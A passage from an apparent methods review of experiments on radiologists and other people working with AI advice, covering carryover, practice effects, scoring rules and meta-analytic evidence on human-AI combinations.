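The crossed design allows a direct test of whether radiologists remembered the AI's advice. In the second session, they judged some patients without AI after seeing the AI's output for them in the first session. They judged other patients without AI in both sessions. The assignment of patients to these two groups was random. If radiologists remembered the advice, their unaided answers should have been closer to the AI's for the patients they had previously seen with AI than for the others.

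Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's when they could see its output in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in the earlier one. This test is well chosen because a counterbalanced study is biased if aided and unaided readings have different carryover effects.

The test can't detect anything that affects both groups of patients equally. For example, radiologists may have remembered their own first answers, or applied general lessons from the AI to all patients. The table gives some reason to suspect a general change. The distance between unaided answers and the AI's fell from 0.202 in the first session to 0.185 in the second, a drop equal to over 40% of the AI's direct effect, and it stayed near that level afterwards.

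Practice could also explain this fall. Unaided error dropped over the same sessions, and radiologists who become more accurate will usually move closer to a fairly accurate AI. Chance could explain it too, because Agarwal and colleagues compared each session with the split design but gave no margin of error for the change from one session to the next. They report no evidence that order affected accuracy.

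Another check uses only the first condition each radiologist worked in under the split and crossed designs. At that point nobody had worked in another condition or seen a patient twice, so this is in effect a parallel-group trial with 192 radiologists. Distance from the AI again fell by 0.040. Error rose by 0.011 (95% interval from 0.024 lower to 0.046 higher), and reading time fell by 6 seconds (interval from 38 seconds faster to 25 seconds slower).

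The comparison between people therefore agrees with the comparison within people on the one effect large enough to detect, but it is too imprecise to show much about accuracy or time. Its standard error for accuracy was roughly four times that of the full analysis. It used about an eighth of the readings, which alone would make the standard error about three times as large. Differences between radiologists probably account for much of the remaining increase. Agarwal and colleagues paid teleradiology companies $7.50 to $13 per patient for most of the readings, so adding enough radiologists to make up for the lost precision would have been expensive.

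### Practice had a large effect on time

In the crossed design, radiologists working alone took about 80 seconds less per patient in the fourth session than in the first. The AI added about 6 seconds, or 4%, in the combined analysis of the split and crossed designs. If everyone had worked alone in the first session and with AI in the fourth, the AI would have appeared to save about 76 seconds per patient.

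Agarwal and colleagues attribute the speed-up to familiarity with the interface. But by the fourth session the radiologists had also seen every patient three times, so the crossed design cannot separate practice from memory of the patients. Because of such learning effects, Agarwal and colleagues left the unaided-first design out of their analysis of time.

The reading times that Khosravi and Huo used to test their replay method suggest what the unaided-first design would have shown. Readings took 117 seconds with AI and 176 without, an apparent saving of a third. These times almost certainly come from that design, since the test's roughly 656 readings are three-quarters of the 875 that the design supplied for each history condition. The radiologists had read all 50 patients shortly before they saw the AI's output, so they already knew the software and the patients. The other two designs,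 which varied the order, give no reason to attribute any of the saving to the AI.

### How far the result extends to other repeated cases

Agarwal and colleagues did not randomly assign radiologists to the designs, so the accuracy results alone do not show that repeating cases after a two-week gap is harmless. The radiologists in the crossed design were staff of a healthcare system in Vietnam and were not paid for taking part, while teleradiology companies supplied the rest.

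The groups also differed in how often they recommended treatment or follow-up. Radiologists did so in 40% of their judgments in the crossed design, 27% in the split design and 23% in the unaided-first design. Their recommendations matched the reference standard 68%, 76% and 79% of the time, respectively. Differences between the groups could therefore have hidden an effect of repetition.

The material was also unusually easy to forget. The images were chest X-rays, and the AI gave percentages rather than marking the images. A radiologist might remember a circled nodule for weeks, but probably not that the AI put the probability of clouding at 37%. The result supports reusing routine cases with this kind of output, at least for measuring accuracy. It is very weak evidence for reusing software bugs or legal problems, whose solutions are easier to remember.

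A stronger test would randomly assign radiologists from a single pool to the three designs. It would also include a control group that reads the same cases repeatedly without AI.

### A different score gives a different picture

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed the two designs with repeated patients, along with a study of melanoma diagnosis. They scored each answer as

1 − (stated probability − correct answer)²,

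so higher is better, and compared clinicians using AI with the same clinicians alone and with the AI alone:

| | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, crossed, no history | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| X-rays, crossed, with history | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| X-rays, unaided-first, no history | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| X-rays, unaided-first, with history | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
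| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. In the two X-ray settings with clinical history, the gain over clinicians alone could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues, using much of the same X-ray data, found no average gain from AI.

Squaring penalises large errors more heavily, which may be part of the explanation. Suppose a radiologist gives two healthy patients probabilities of 5% and 45% when working alone, and 15% and 35% with AI. The average error is 0.25 both times, so by Agarwal and colleagues' measure, the AI made no difference. The average squared error falls from 0.1025 to 0.0725, so by Khosravi and Huo's measure, the AI helped.

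In the real data, the AI similarly reduced error when radiologists had been uncertain on their own and increased it when they had been confident that a finding was absent. Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even without AI. Sorting the cases by the AI's probability avoids that problem. In that comparison, the AI helped when its probability was very low and did harm when it was in the middle range.

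The reanalysis also leaves out the split design, which had 159 of the 227 radiologists, because the reanalysis needs aided and unaided answers from the same person on the same case. It scores one outcome per reading, while the original analysis scores two.

In the reanalysis, the gains over clinicians alone were more than three times as large in the unaided-first design as in the crossed design. A second look at the same case would produce this pattern, because the reading with AI always came second in the unaided-first design. If the crossed design gives the true effect of the AI, about three-quarters of the gain in the unaided-first design came from something other than the AI. But the difference between the designs could also be due to chance or to their having different radiologists.

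Paired answers are still valuable, because they show how people combine the AI's evidence with their own. Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to the two designs that have them:

log odds with AI = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds alone

A radiologist who gave full weight to both sources of evidence would have *b* = *d* = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding is 50% likely and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by ten. Full weight would raise the probability to 91%, but a weight of 0.26 raises it to only 65%. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both come from the same X-ray. They can therefore count the same evidence twice, which helps explain why the AI sometimes made them less accurate.

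How the AI compares with radiologists also depends on the reference standard. When the five specialists' answers were the standard, the AI had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When the standard was the pooled answers of other participants who had the clinical history but no AI, it was better than only 43%.

The AI's measured effect also depended on the standard for the correct answer. It reduced radiologists' error by 0.006 when Agarwal and colleagues used the specialists' average probability as the standard, but increased it by 0.019 when they used other participants' readings of the X-ray alone. The second standard favours unaided answers because it is made up of unaided answers. Even so, the choice of standard changed the estimate more than the choice of design did.

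### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI often did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI working alone. The AI tools are now old, but the collection shows how researchers have usually tested them.

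On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone or the AI alone (0.07 to 0.39 lower). The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because two tests suggested that researchers were more likely to publish favourable results. The same tests showed no sign of this in the comparison with the better of the two.

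The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the experiments used the same procedure and an AI that was 73% accurate. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

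The size of the gain over people alone also varied with the experimental design (p = 0.029). This is weak evidence that the design itself causes bias, because Vaccaro and colleagues examined 11 characteristics of the experiments, and researchers choose different designs for different tasks and participants. The p-value does not show which designs gave larger gains. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is more informative because it used the same AI and collection of cases throughout.

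### Few experiments gave people a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session and 30 cases. Only ten papers told participants the correct answers as they went along, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. In 114 of the 370 results, people answered alone before they saw the AI's output, so the overall averages mix two ways of working.

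When the AI explained its answers and participants were told the correct ones, people working with the AI scored 0.30 standard deviations above the better of the person alone and the AI alone, though the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they scored 0.31 below (0.11 to 0.48 below). Feedback may have taught people when to trust the AI.

However, none of the experiments randomised feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. Only five papers combined feedback with explanations, and one of them supplied more than half of the results from those five.

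Studies that give feedback need new cases throughout, because reviewers cannot judge a case again once they have learned the correct answer. They also need to give the same feedback to reviewers working without AI, because feedback can make people better at the task as well as at judging the AI.
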